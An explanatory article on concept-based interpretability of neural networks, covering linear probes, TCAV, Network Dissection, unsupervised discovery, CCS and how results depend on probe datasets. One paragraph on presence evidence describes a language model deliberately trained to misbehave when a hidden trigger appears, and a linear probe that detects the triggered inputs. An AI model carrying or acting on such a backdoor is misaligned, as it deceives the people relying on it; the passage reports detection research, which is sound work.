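# Finding Concepts in Neural Networks With and Without Labelled Examples

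## What does it mean to find a concept in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A network that classifies photographs turns each picture into a long list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on, until the last list holds one score for each possible class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Anyone with access to the network can print out the lists in between, but people learn almost nothing from reading them. Concept-based interpretability tries to explain these lists through concepts, which are properties that people can recognise across many inputs, such as a colour, a texture, an object part or the truth of a statement. An older kind of explanation, the saliency map, marks the pixels that most affect the score of a single picture, but the viewer has to work out what those pixels have in common. A concept-based explanation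 can address whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" as a whole.

Researchers mean different things by "concept". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any distinct, reusable unit of information as a concept, even one that people have no word for. They add that most research is limited to concepts that people can readily understand.

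### Activations, directions and probes

Each step of the computation is a layer, and the numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations. Researchers treat these numbers as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but suppose for simplicity that a picture classifier has a layer with only two. A striped shirt gives (4, 1) and a striped awning (7, 7), while a plain shirt gives (1, 2) and a plain awning (5, 10). Neither number alone separates the striped pictures from the plain ones, but a combination of the two does. Twice the first number minus the second is 7 for both striped pictures and 0 for both plain ones.

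A linear probe is a classifier that finds such combinations. It takes activations as input, learns a weight for each one and a constant, and predicts a label from the weighted sum plus the constant. Here the weights could be (2, −1) and the constant −3.5, so that striped pictures score 3.5 and plain ones −3.5. The boundary between the two groups is the line where the score is zero. The vector (2, −1) is perpendicular to that line and points toward the striped side. It is a concept direction, which is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept.

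Cosine similarity measures how closely a new picture's vector points the same way as a concept's direction. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites, whatever their lengths. If a zebra gives (6, 2), its dot product with the direction (2, −1) is 10 and its cosine similarity is about 0.71. A horse at (3, 6) has a cosine similarity of 0. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used this measure to sort pictures that had not been used to fit the direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. A direction reflects whatever its examples share, including features that the person who chose them did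 not have in mind.

All of this assumes that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis is that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, one for every concept, while the weak form is that some concepts are represented this way. Barez and colleagues cite as evidence for the weak form the success of linear probes and of experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. They also list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

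### Supplied and discovered concepts

There are two ways to find a concept direction. A person who suspects that a classifier relies on stripes can collect pictures with and without them, run both sets through the network and look for the direction that separates them. "Striped" is then a supplied concept, because the person chose it and defined it with labelled examples before the analysis began. Someone without a concept in mind can instead use an algorithm to extract recurring patterns from the activations, called discovered concepts, and then examine what each one responds to. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "concept detection", which starts from a concept the user specifies, and "unsupervised concept discovery", which uses no annotations to define the concepts.

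Finding a supplied concept requires a probe dataset, which is a set of inputs labelled for that concept that a researcher runs through a trained network to locate or test it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a new dataset, separate from the model's training data. A large example is Broden, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled for *Network Dissection* from five image collections, with most of the labels drawn pixel by pixel. *Network Dissection* fits no model to these labels. For each unit in a layer, it finds the places where the unit's response is in its top 0.5 per cent and compares them with the regions that people labelled "lamp" or "cat". The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and a unit counts as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04.

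Each unit is also a direction in activation space, the one along its own axis. Bau and colleagues tested whether these directions match concepts better than others do by applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units. The rotated layer carries the same information, and a suitably adjusted network could classify just as well from it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. So in that network, single units lined up with nameable concepts far more often than arbitrary directions did. Barez and colleagues recount that later work found single units often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which turned attention to directions that combine many units. The two findings are compatible because a unit can match a concept better than a random direction does but less well than a well-chosen one.

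When researchers supply the concepts, they can only find the ones on their list. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit which matches a concept absent from Broden will score badly. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) adds that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may fail to think of the right ones. Its method of discovering concepts ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", and a person might well not have thought to supply jerseys as a concept. Discovery also has a drawback, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes for networks designed around concepts from the start. Supervision gives precise control over the concepts, and without it users have to work out what each one means.

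### Where people enter the process

The division into methods with and without labels is rather coarse. Human input can enter when someone chooses the concept, when an algorithm fits the direction, and when someone names or checks the result. A method that uses no labels at one of these stages can still depend on people at another.

The table places six methods accordingly. Network Dissection is the unit-matching procedure just described. TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), from Kim and colleagues, measures how a class score responds to a small step along a supplied direction. ACE, from Ghorbani and colleagues, cuts pictures into segments and groups the similar ones. Matrix factorisation approximates activations as weighted sums of a few shared directions; its row in the table follows ICE, the version that Kůr and colleagues work through. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra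 network that learns many such directions and uses few of them for each input. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which seeks a direction that gives the "yes" and "no" versions of a question opposite truth values.

| Method | Choosing the concept | Fitting the direction | Naming or checking the result |
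|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Researchers compile a list of labelled concepts | No fitting; pixel labels serve to score existing units | The best-matching label becomes the name; human raters can check it |
| TCAV | The user picks the concept | The user supplies examples of it, plus random or contrasting examples | The name comes with the examples; the user checks it by sorting pictures and repeating the fit |
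| ACE | The user picks a class, not a concept | Pictures of that class, without concept labels | People look at the groups of segments and name them |
| Matrix factorisation (ICE) | The user picks a class and the number of concepts | Pictures of that class, without concept labels | People name each direction from highlighted regions and typical pictures |
| Sparse autoencoder | Nobody picks a concept; researchers pick the layer and the inputs | A large set of inputs, without concept labels | People or language models describe what each direction responds to |
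| CCS | Researchers pick the property, truth, and a set of yes-no questions | Both answers to each question, without the correct one marked | Somebody settles which side means "yes"; correct answers serve to measure accuracy |

TCAV needs a probe dataset because it finds a concept's direction by fitting to examples, though it is sometimes listed among methods that don't need one. The mistake may come from an advantage that Kim and colleagues stress, which is that the examples do not have to come from the network's training data and the concept does not have to be one of the classes the network learned. The user can collect a small set of examples after training, and some of the experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The person who picks the pictures supplies the link between the direction and a word such as "striped". Kim and colleagues also point out that a random set of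 pictures yields a direction just as easily as a set of striped ones, so they repeat the fit many times and test whether the scores are consistent.

Unsupervised methods still need some human input. In the published experiments, ACE used 50 pictures of each class, which somebody had already sorted into classes. In ICE, the user also chooses how many concepts to find. The supervised and unsupervised families share part of their method too, since ACE ends by computing a TCAV score, with its groups of segments in place of the user's examples.

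CCS depends on people most heavily in the choice of its inputs. These are contrast pairs, each made of two versions of one question, the first answered "yes" and the second "no". Burns and colleagues built the method around a property of truth, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, because they expected few other features of a language model to behave this way. The algorithm never receives the correct answers, but its inputs already reflect what the researchers hope to find. The direction it returns may still not represent truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) raises the problem that, once the method has removed the plain difference between "yes" and "no", the most prominent difference left in the pairs may not be knowledge. The training objective also does not determine which end of the direction means "yes". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues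 took the better of the two readings on each test set, a step that uses the correct answers.

### Validity, reliability and three different claims

Any of these results can be judged on validity and reliability. A result is valid if it measures the concept it is named after and, where a researcher claims this, if the network uses that concept. It is reliable if it recurs despite changes that should not matter much, such as a different dataset, prompt, layer or random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run). A result can be reliable without being valid. If every striped picture in a probe dataset is a zebra on grass, the probe may find a direction for grass on every run. Disagreement between layers needs more careful interpretation than disagreement between seeds, because Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominate the early layers of an image classifier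 and that more detectors for objects and parts appear in the later ones. A direction for "wheel" may be missing from an early layer only because detectors for parts tend to appear later.

"The network has a concept of stripes" can express three claims, about presence, meaning and use, and each of them requires its own evidence.

Presence is the claim that the activations contain the information. A linear probe that predicts "striped" correctly on new pictures supports this claim, although a flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy. Accuracy of 90 per cent on stripes is very weak evidence if the probe also reaches 85 per cent on random labels. A linear probe can also score badly when the information is present,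 because the information may be in a form that the probe cannot read. For some purposes presence is enough. A warning system, for example, can work even if nobody knows what the model does with the information. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. A simple linear detector, fitted on general questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a standard measure of separation) of over 99 per cent.

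The claim about meaning is that the direction stands for stripes and not for something that accompanies them. Accuracy on pictures like those in the probe dataset cannot establish this. The test needs pictures where stripes appear without their usual surroundings, and the surroundings without stripes, such as striped shirts indoors and plain horses on grass. Human judgement also helps, within limits. Bau and colleagues asked raters whether the label that Network Dissection gave a unit described the image regions to which the unit responded most. In the last convolutional layer of their test network, raters accepted 71 per cent of these labels and 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines", and both labels fit the pictures.

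Philosophers have a related worry about error. *Use and usability* (2026) supposes that objects that merely look like faces produce the same activity in the brain's face area as real faces do. This is a mistake only if we assume that the area's task is to find faces. Otherwise, its concept may just be "face-like thing". Similarly, a "striped" direction that responds to a radiator grille is mistaken only if we assume that its task is to find stripes.

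To say that a network uses information is to claim that the information affects its output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probing relies on what activity correlates with, not on how that activity affects later processing. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the same criticism of Network Dissection, which does not show whether removing a unit would change how the network handles the concept. Some philosophers include use in the definition of a representation. Harding's 2023 criteria require that the system use the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a particular task makes statements about representation less general.

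TCAV goes somewhat further than a probe because it computes how the class score would respond to a small step along the direction. But a response shows only that the direction matters to the score. The direction may still represent something other than the concept it is named after.

A more direct test removes the information and then runs the rest of the network. Amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues describe it, subtracts from an activation vector the part that lies along the probe's direction. In the two-number example, that part of the zebra's (6, 2) is 2 × (2, −1), and subtracting it leaves (2, 4), which gets the same probe result as a plain picture. If the score for "zebra" drops sharply, the network was using something that lay along that direction, though the subtraction may have removed other concepts along with stripes. If the score stays the same, the network may not have used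 the stripes, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

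## How does TCAV test a concept that a person supplies?

TCAV estimates how the score for a class such as "fire engine" would change if the activations moved slightly toward a concept such as "red". The user supplies the concept as a set of pictures and chooses the class and the layer to examine.

### From pictures to a direction

Along with pictures of red objects, the user needs a second set, normally random pictures. The network processes both sets, and software records the activations at the chosen layer. A layer in an image classifier often computes the same features at every position on a grid, and Kim and colleagues join the numbers from all positions into one long vector. They then train a linear probe to separate the red pictures' vectors from the random pictures' vectors. The probe's direction, scaled to a length of 1, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

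The two groups rarely separate cleanly. These classifiers are typically 80 to 95 per cent accurate, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). If the two sets are the same size, an accuracy near 50 per cent on pictures not used to fit the classifier would mean that the direction has little to do with red.

### From a direction to a score

The remaining layers of the network turn the activations into a raw score for each class. For every picture of a fire engine, software computes the gradient of the "fire engine" score, a vector with one entry for each activation. Each entry is the rate at which the score rises as that activation increases. The picture's sensitivity to red is the dot product of this gradient with the CAV:

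S = gradient · v

This number, a directional derivative, is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move very slightly toward red. Many saliency maps also use derivatives, one for each pixel. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the CAV for red is (0.6, 0.8), and the user has four pictures of fire engines.

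| Picture | Gradient | Sensitivity to red |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Picture B counts as much as picture A, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large. If C's sensitivity were −5, the average over the four pictures would drop from 0.775 to −0.425, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could take size into account, but they chose the share of positive values because it is easy to interpret for a whole class.

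A TCAV score of 0 means that a step toward red lowers the class score for every picture, so the effect is consistent. A concept with no consistent effect should give scores that average about 0.5 over many fits. The derivative describes only a tiny step, so it does not measure how far the class score would fall if the fire engine were blue.

### The significance test

To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically fit each concept 500 times, with different random pictures each time. Every fit gives its own TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

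t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of fits).

With ten fits, an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1, t is about 7.9, far above the common threshold of roughly 2. Kim and colleagues also halve the permitted probability of a false alarm because they test two hypotheses (a Bonferroni correction). In one of their networks, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" at a middle layer, but they discarded it because it failed the test. "Striped" had the highest score for zebras in all the results that passed.

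The test measures how consistently the score differs from 0.5, not how important the concept is. With 500 fits and the same standard deviation, an average of only 0.52 gives a t of about 4.5 and passes easily. Every fit uses the same pictures of the concept and changes only the random pictures, so all the fits can pick up the same unintended feature. The test also assumes that 0.5 is the neutral value. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's score with the average score of CAVs fitted to random pictures.

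A concept can also pass the test because the network represents it in nearly the same direction as another concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of coloured shapes in which triangles could be any colour but no other shape could be red. One class, "striped triangles", depended only on texture and shape. The CAV for "red" pointed partly toward "triangle", and "red" received a high TCAV score for this class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red. This accuracy shows that the network could recognise striped triangles without red, but red may still have slightly raised the class score in images that contained it.

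### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To find out which concept matters more, a user can train the classifier to separate pictures of brown hair from pictures of black hair, instead of from random pictures. Kim and colleagues call this relative TCAV. With three or more concepts, the user contrasts each one with all the others together, for example stripes with a mixture of dots and meshes. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

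A relative CAV points toward one concept and away from the concepts it is compared with. If "red" scores highly against "green" for fire engines, red may raise the class score, green may lower it, or both. The result depends on which concepts the user chose to compare, and a concept can score highest even if none of the concepts affects the class score much.

### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues applied relative TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. They found that red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are reassuring but weak evidence, because most people would have guessed them and a flawed method could produce them too. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", which pointed to a bias the network had probably learned from its training pictures.

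For the class "dumbbell", TCAV found "arms" more important than the other concepts, using only 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine. An earlier project had used a different technique, which generates pictures that strongly activate part of a network, and its pictures of dumbbells showed an arm attached. This agreement is stronger evidence than the fire engine result, since few people would expect a network to treat an arm as part of a dumbbell.

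The accuracy of the linear classifiers shows how easily a concept can be read from each layer, even before anyone computes a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues measured this accuracy on held-out pictures. It was high at every layer for colours and rose in the later layers for more complex concepts, such as people and objects. Information about colour is therefore present throughout the network, whether or not a class score depends on it.

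In the paper's most careful test, Kim and colleagues used networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They printed a word at the bottom of each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber. In the first version of the dataset, the word always named the object. In the others, a random word replaced the correct one with a fixed probability, such as 30 per cent. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different amount of noise. A network could learn to classify by the photograph, the caption or both.

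To find out what each network had learned, Kim and colleagues tested it on photographs without captions. High accuracy meant the network could rely on the photograph, and low accuracy suggested it had depended on the caption. They fitted one CAV to photographs of the class and another to captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks, and the TCAV score was higher for the photograph than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the photograph.

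This is good evidence that TCAV scores can track what a network uses. But the published comparison covers only these two classes, and its ground truth is approximate because removing captions tests only indirectly whether the network relies on them. A printed word is also much easier to separate from its surroundings than most concepts.

Kim and colleagues then showed saliency maps from the same experiment to 50 online workers, who rated how important the photograph and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the study is evidence against saliency maps but does not show that people would interpret TCAV better.

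In the medical example, a network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade these photographs by signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors associate with that grade and a low score to an unrelated one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like the network to give this sign less weight. TCAV had suggested a plausible cause for a known error, but confirming it would have required changing the network's use of the sign and checking whether the errors became rarer.

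### Matching single units to labels

Network Dissection matches labels to a network's individual units, whereas a CAV can point in any direction. Bau and colleagues compare the regions where a unit responds most strongly with the labelled regions in Broden, after enlarging the unit's coarser grid of activations to the picture's size. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels across the whole collection, red covers 9,000 and the two share 800, the score is the 800 shared pixels divided by the 9,200 covered by either, or about 0.09. This exceeds the threshold of 0.04, so the unit counts as a detector for red unless another label fits it better.

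Broden has labels for 584 objects, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, among other concepts. Software labelled the colours by giving every pixel a common colour name, following research on how people perceive and name colours.

The thresholds make common colours hard to detect. Only the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's responses count, so its regions cover roughly 0.5 per cent of all pixels. Each pixel has one of the eleven colours, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent. A unit whose regions all lay within an average colour would score only about 0.5 / 9, or 0.055. If a colour covered more than 12.5 per cent of the pixels, even a perfect unit would score below the 0.04 threshold, so the lack of a detector for such a colour is very little evidence about the network.

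One of Bau and colleagues' comparisons does support the colour labels. They found almost no units that detected colours in a network that had learned to add colour to black-and-white pictures. This makes sense, because the network never received colour as an input.

### Fitting a direction to a measurement

TCAV requires the user to sort pictures into those that show a concept and those that do not, or into rival concepts. This is awkward for properties that come in degrees, such as the size of a cell nucleus or the amount of blue in a picture. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the two groups with a measurement of each picture. They used least squares to find the direction v whose dot product with the activations predicts that measurement with the smallest sum of squared errors. This regression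 concept vector points toward larger values of the property, and they calculated sensitivities from it as in TCAV.

Their first study measured cell nuclei in breast tissue. *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes* (Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk, 2019) examined colour and texture, and *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) added handwritten digits and the blood vessels of the retina. Many of the texture measures are standard formulas based on how often pairs of grey levels occur in neighbouring pixels. For example, "contrast" is high when neighbouring pixels differ strongly, and "correlation" is high when one pixel's grey level predicts its neighbour's well.

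| Pictures | Attributes | How the attributes were measured |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue | Area, eccentricity (how elongated a shape is) and Euler number (pieces minus holes) of the nuclei; three texture measures, including contrast and correlation | From outlines that people had drawn around the nuclei, and from the pixels inside them |
| Textured surfaces | Eight hues, whiteness, blackness and colourfulness; six texture measures | Share of pixels in each colour range; a published formula for colourfulness; texture formulas applied to the pixels |
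| Handwritten digits | Area, perimeter and eccentricity | From a version of each digit in pure black and white |
| Retinal vessels | Six measures of how curved, twisted and wide the vessels are | From vessel maps drawn by another network |

The blueness of a picture, for instance, is the fraction of its pixels that are blue. The user still needs a probe dataset, but its labels are numbers. For colour, once a person has decided which hues count as blue, a computer can calculate the label for each picture.

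R² measures the quality of the fit as the share of the variation in the measurement that the direction accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Graziani and colleagues used it to compare a network trained on correctly labelled textures with one trained on random labels. Orange and red were markedly easier to read from the first network, but green and blue did not differ significantly. So a network can represent a colour clearly even when the colour has no connection to the labels it learned. Graziani and colleagues suggest that colour helped the second network to memorise its pictures. They did not test whether its outputs depended on colour, so these results show only whether colour is represented.

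The fit also depends on how a researcher prepares the activations. In the breast tissue network, Graziani and colleagues kept only the highest value of each feature across all positions, which makes the vector much shorter. This raised R² for the area of the nuclei from 0.46 to 0.60 at the last layer they examined, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0 at an early layer.

To summarise the sensitivities of a whole class, Graziani and colleagues proposed the Br score:

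Br = R² × (average sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

They then divide by the largest absolute value among the concepts tested, so that scores run from −1 to 1. For the four fire engines, the average is 0.775 and the standard deviation is about 0.98. If R² were 0.5, Br would be about 0.39 before this division. A negative Br means that the property lowers the class score on average, and a poor fit brings Br closer to zero.

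The Br and TCAV scores can indicate opposite directions for the same effect. In Graziani and colleagues' 2020 results for breast tissue, larger nuclei had a TCAV score of 0.34 for "tumour", so the sensitivity was negative for most pictures. But the Br score was 0.10, so the average sensitivity was positive. A minority of pictures with large positive sensitivities must have outweighed the rest.

The R² term guards against a failure that the significance test can miss. In the breast tissue study, no direction predicted the Euler number reliably, and Graziani and colleagues suspected that their vectors for it were random. The Euler number's TCAV score still passed the significance test over 30 repetitions, but its Br score did not differ from zero.

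Br measures how uniform an effect is more than how large it is. If every sensitivity were ten times smaller, the average and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and Br would stay the same. Dividing by the largest value also guarantees that some concept scores 1 or −1, even if none of them matters much.

The comparison with TCAV on handwritten digits was a little unfair too. For a network that told ones from zeros, Graziani and colleagues report TCAV scores of 1 for eccentricity and 0 for area and perimeter, and conclude that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant. But in Kim and colleagues' two-sided test, a consistent score of 0 is as far from neutral as a score of 1. The scores of 0 showed that a larger area or perimeter always counted against "one", which agrees with the strongly negative Br scores.

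*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, lists TCAV among the methods that test an existing model for predefined concepts, and notes that such explanations require the work of curating concept labels. Measurements reduce that work only when software can make them. Counting blue pixels takes almost no work, but the breast tissue study relied on a collection in which people had outlined more than 21,000 nuclei. When experts cannot express a concept as a measurement, Graziani and colleagues recommend going back to CAVs and sets of examples.

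## How much does the answer depend on the examples supplied?

Two people who test the same network for "chair" will probably collect different pictures of chairs. Ideally, they would still get similar results. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by explaining one network with two different probe datasets, and the two sets of explanations had little in common.

### One network, two collections of pictures

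The network was a ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, trained to sort photographs into the 365 kinds of scene in the Places365 dataset. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both are included in Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues started with a simple method that predicts the network's chosen class from the objects people had labelled in each picture. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labelled pictures came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also among the top concepts for "cornfield".

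Network Dissection gives each unit the label that best matches its responses. It found a label for 123 units in both ADE20k and Pascal, and for 60 of them the two labels were very different (the paper's appendix counts 69). One unit was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units in the appendix passed the threshold for both of their labels, so units that respond to several concepts seem to explain little of the disagreement. Some of it may arise because a unit can only receive a label that the collection contains.

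For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose 32 reasonably common concepts and fitted one CAV for each concept in each collection, at the layer just before the output. They measured how well each CAV worked as a classifier by its AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent and perfect sorting gives 100.

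| Concept | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs | AUC on ADE20k (%) | AUC on Pascal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0 | 79.3 |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| Average of all 32 | 0.087 | 92.0 | 88.1 |

The paper's text gives the average similarity as 0.078, but by either figure the two directions for a typical concept are almost at right angles. This layer has 512 units, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine similarity between −0.09 and 0.09. The average over 32 concepts is clearly above the zero expected for random pairs, but many individual pairs look no more alike than random ones.

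Pascal and ADE20k contain very different pictures. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room around it, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

As a remedy, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer, retrained it on the probe pictures to reproduce the network's original predictions, and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate was 75.7 per cent on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. It was 89.3 per cent for a bird classifier whose probe and training pictures came from the same source. If the network's own features cannot reproduce its predictions from a probe dataset, a short list of labelled concepts is unlikely to do better.

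This advice makes TCAV less convenient, because pictures from a search engine may not resemble the training data. Large collections with concept labels are also rare, so most researchers use whichever one is available.

### Accurate classifiers that disagree

Both CAVs in a pair can be accurate even when their cosine similarity is low. Suppose that two activations both rise when a picture contains a chair. In one collection, the second activation also responds to something common, such as tables, so the classifier relies on the first and its weights are (1, 0). In the other collection, the first activation is the unreliable one, and the weights are (0, 1). Both classifiers are accurate and both use real information about chairs, but their cosine similarity is 0. A layer with hundreds of activations allows many more solutions like these. So the low similarities are not evidence that the network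 lacks information about the concept.

Differences between directions are a bigger problem for TCAV, because it takes the dot product of the direction and a gradient. If the gradient of the class score is (2, −1), the first direction gives a sensitivity of 2 and the second gives −1. One user would report that chairs raise the score and the other that they lower it. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions, not the TCAV scores, so their experiment shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

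A further test, sorting Pascal's pictures with the direction fitted to ADE20k and ADE20k's pictures with the direction fitted to Pascal, would help to interpret the low similarities. If both directions still sorted well, they would be two ways of reading the same concept. If they sorted badly, at least one of them would depend on something peculiar to its own collection.

### Replacing the classifier's weights

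Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that a classifier's weights are the wrong direction to use. The weights separate two groups, partly by cancelling out whatever else varies between pictures. Here are a made-up layer's two activations for each of four pictures.

| | Dark picture | Bright picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Striped | (3, 1) | (7, 5) |

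Stripes add 2 to the first activation and don't change the second. Brightness adds 4 to both. The first activation minus the second is 0 for both plain pictures and 2 for both striped ones, so a good classifier has weights along (1, −1). The −1 is there only to subtract the brightness.

Now suppose a class score depends only on the second activation, so its gradient is (0, 1). Adding stripes to a picture cannot change this score. But the sensitivity along (1, −1) is negative for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0, which a user would take to mean that stripes consistently lower the class score.

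Pahde and colleagues instead subtract the average activations of the pictures without the concept from the average of those with it:

v = mean with the concept − mean without it

In the example this is (5, 3) − (3, 3) = (2, 0), which is the change stripes cause in the activations, and the sensitivity is correctly 0. The result is called a pattern-based CAV. The name comes from a distinction between "patterns" and "filters" in brain-imaging research, where a filter is the set of weights a classifier uses.

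The classifier's weights can also misrepresent a concept's effect when activations have different scales. If one activation becomes a thousand times larger, the concept's effect on it grows a thousandfold, but the classifier needs only a thousandth of the weight on it to make the same prediction. The difference of means grows in proportion to the concept's effect.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of noise. As unrelated variation becomes more correlated across activations, the classifier's weights turn further from the difference of means and the classifier becomes more accurate. A more accurate classifier can therefore give TCAV a worse direction. This may also partly explain why ADE20k and Pascal gave such different CAVs, since each collection has its own unrelated variation to cancel.

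To test their method, Pahde and colleagues needed pictures for which they knew a concept's true direction. They printed timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma photographs in a skin cancer dataset, brightened some of the hand X-rays in another, and used computer-generated birds whose parts they could swap. When a picture has two versions, one with the concept and one without, the difference between their activations gives the concept's direction for that picture. In VGG16, an older image-recognition network, the difference of means was closer to this direction than a standard classifier's weights were at all 13 convolutional layers in all three datasets. As expected, the standard classifier was better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

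The TCAV results are also encouraging, though the test was lenient. Each class of bird had one defining part, such as a wing or a beak, and the other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. The difference of means gave the largest possible distance in all three networks, while the classifiers' weights gave a smaller distance in two of them. But the distance does not depend on the sign of the effect, so a method that got the sign wrong could also score well.

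They then used the directions to train networks to ignore the timestamps. In VGG16, the share of relevance that a saliency method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62 to 26 per cent with the difference of means, but only to 54 per cent with the best classifier. In the other two networks the share fell only slightly, for example from 55 to 52 per cent.

The difference of means also has a weakness, because it assumes that unrelated variation is equally common in both groups. Suppose three quarters of the striped pictures are bright and three quarters of the plain ones are dark. The averages are then (6, 4) and (2, 2), and their difference is (4, 2), which points partly toward brightness. For the score that depends only on the second activation, this direction wrongly gives a positive sensitivity, and the classifier's weights still wrongly give a negative one. Pahde and colleagues leave separating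 correlated concepts to future work, and they recommend the classifier's weights for detecting whether a concept is present. They did not test their method on ADE20k or Pascal, so whether it would bring those two sets of CAVs closer together is unknown.

### Changing only the random pictures

Even when the pictures of the concept stay the same, a new set of random pictures gives a slightly different CAV. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the variance of the common kinds of CAV, added up over all their entries, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many examples cuts the variance to a tenth.

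In experiments with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of the TCAV scores fell at first and then often levelled off. The paper suggests that this happens because some pictures of the class are borderline. A TCAV score depends only on whether each picture's sensitivity is positive or negative, so a picture whose sensitivity is 0.001 with one CAV and −0.001 with the next is counted differently, however small the difference between the two CAVs.

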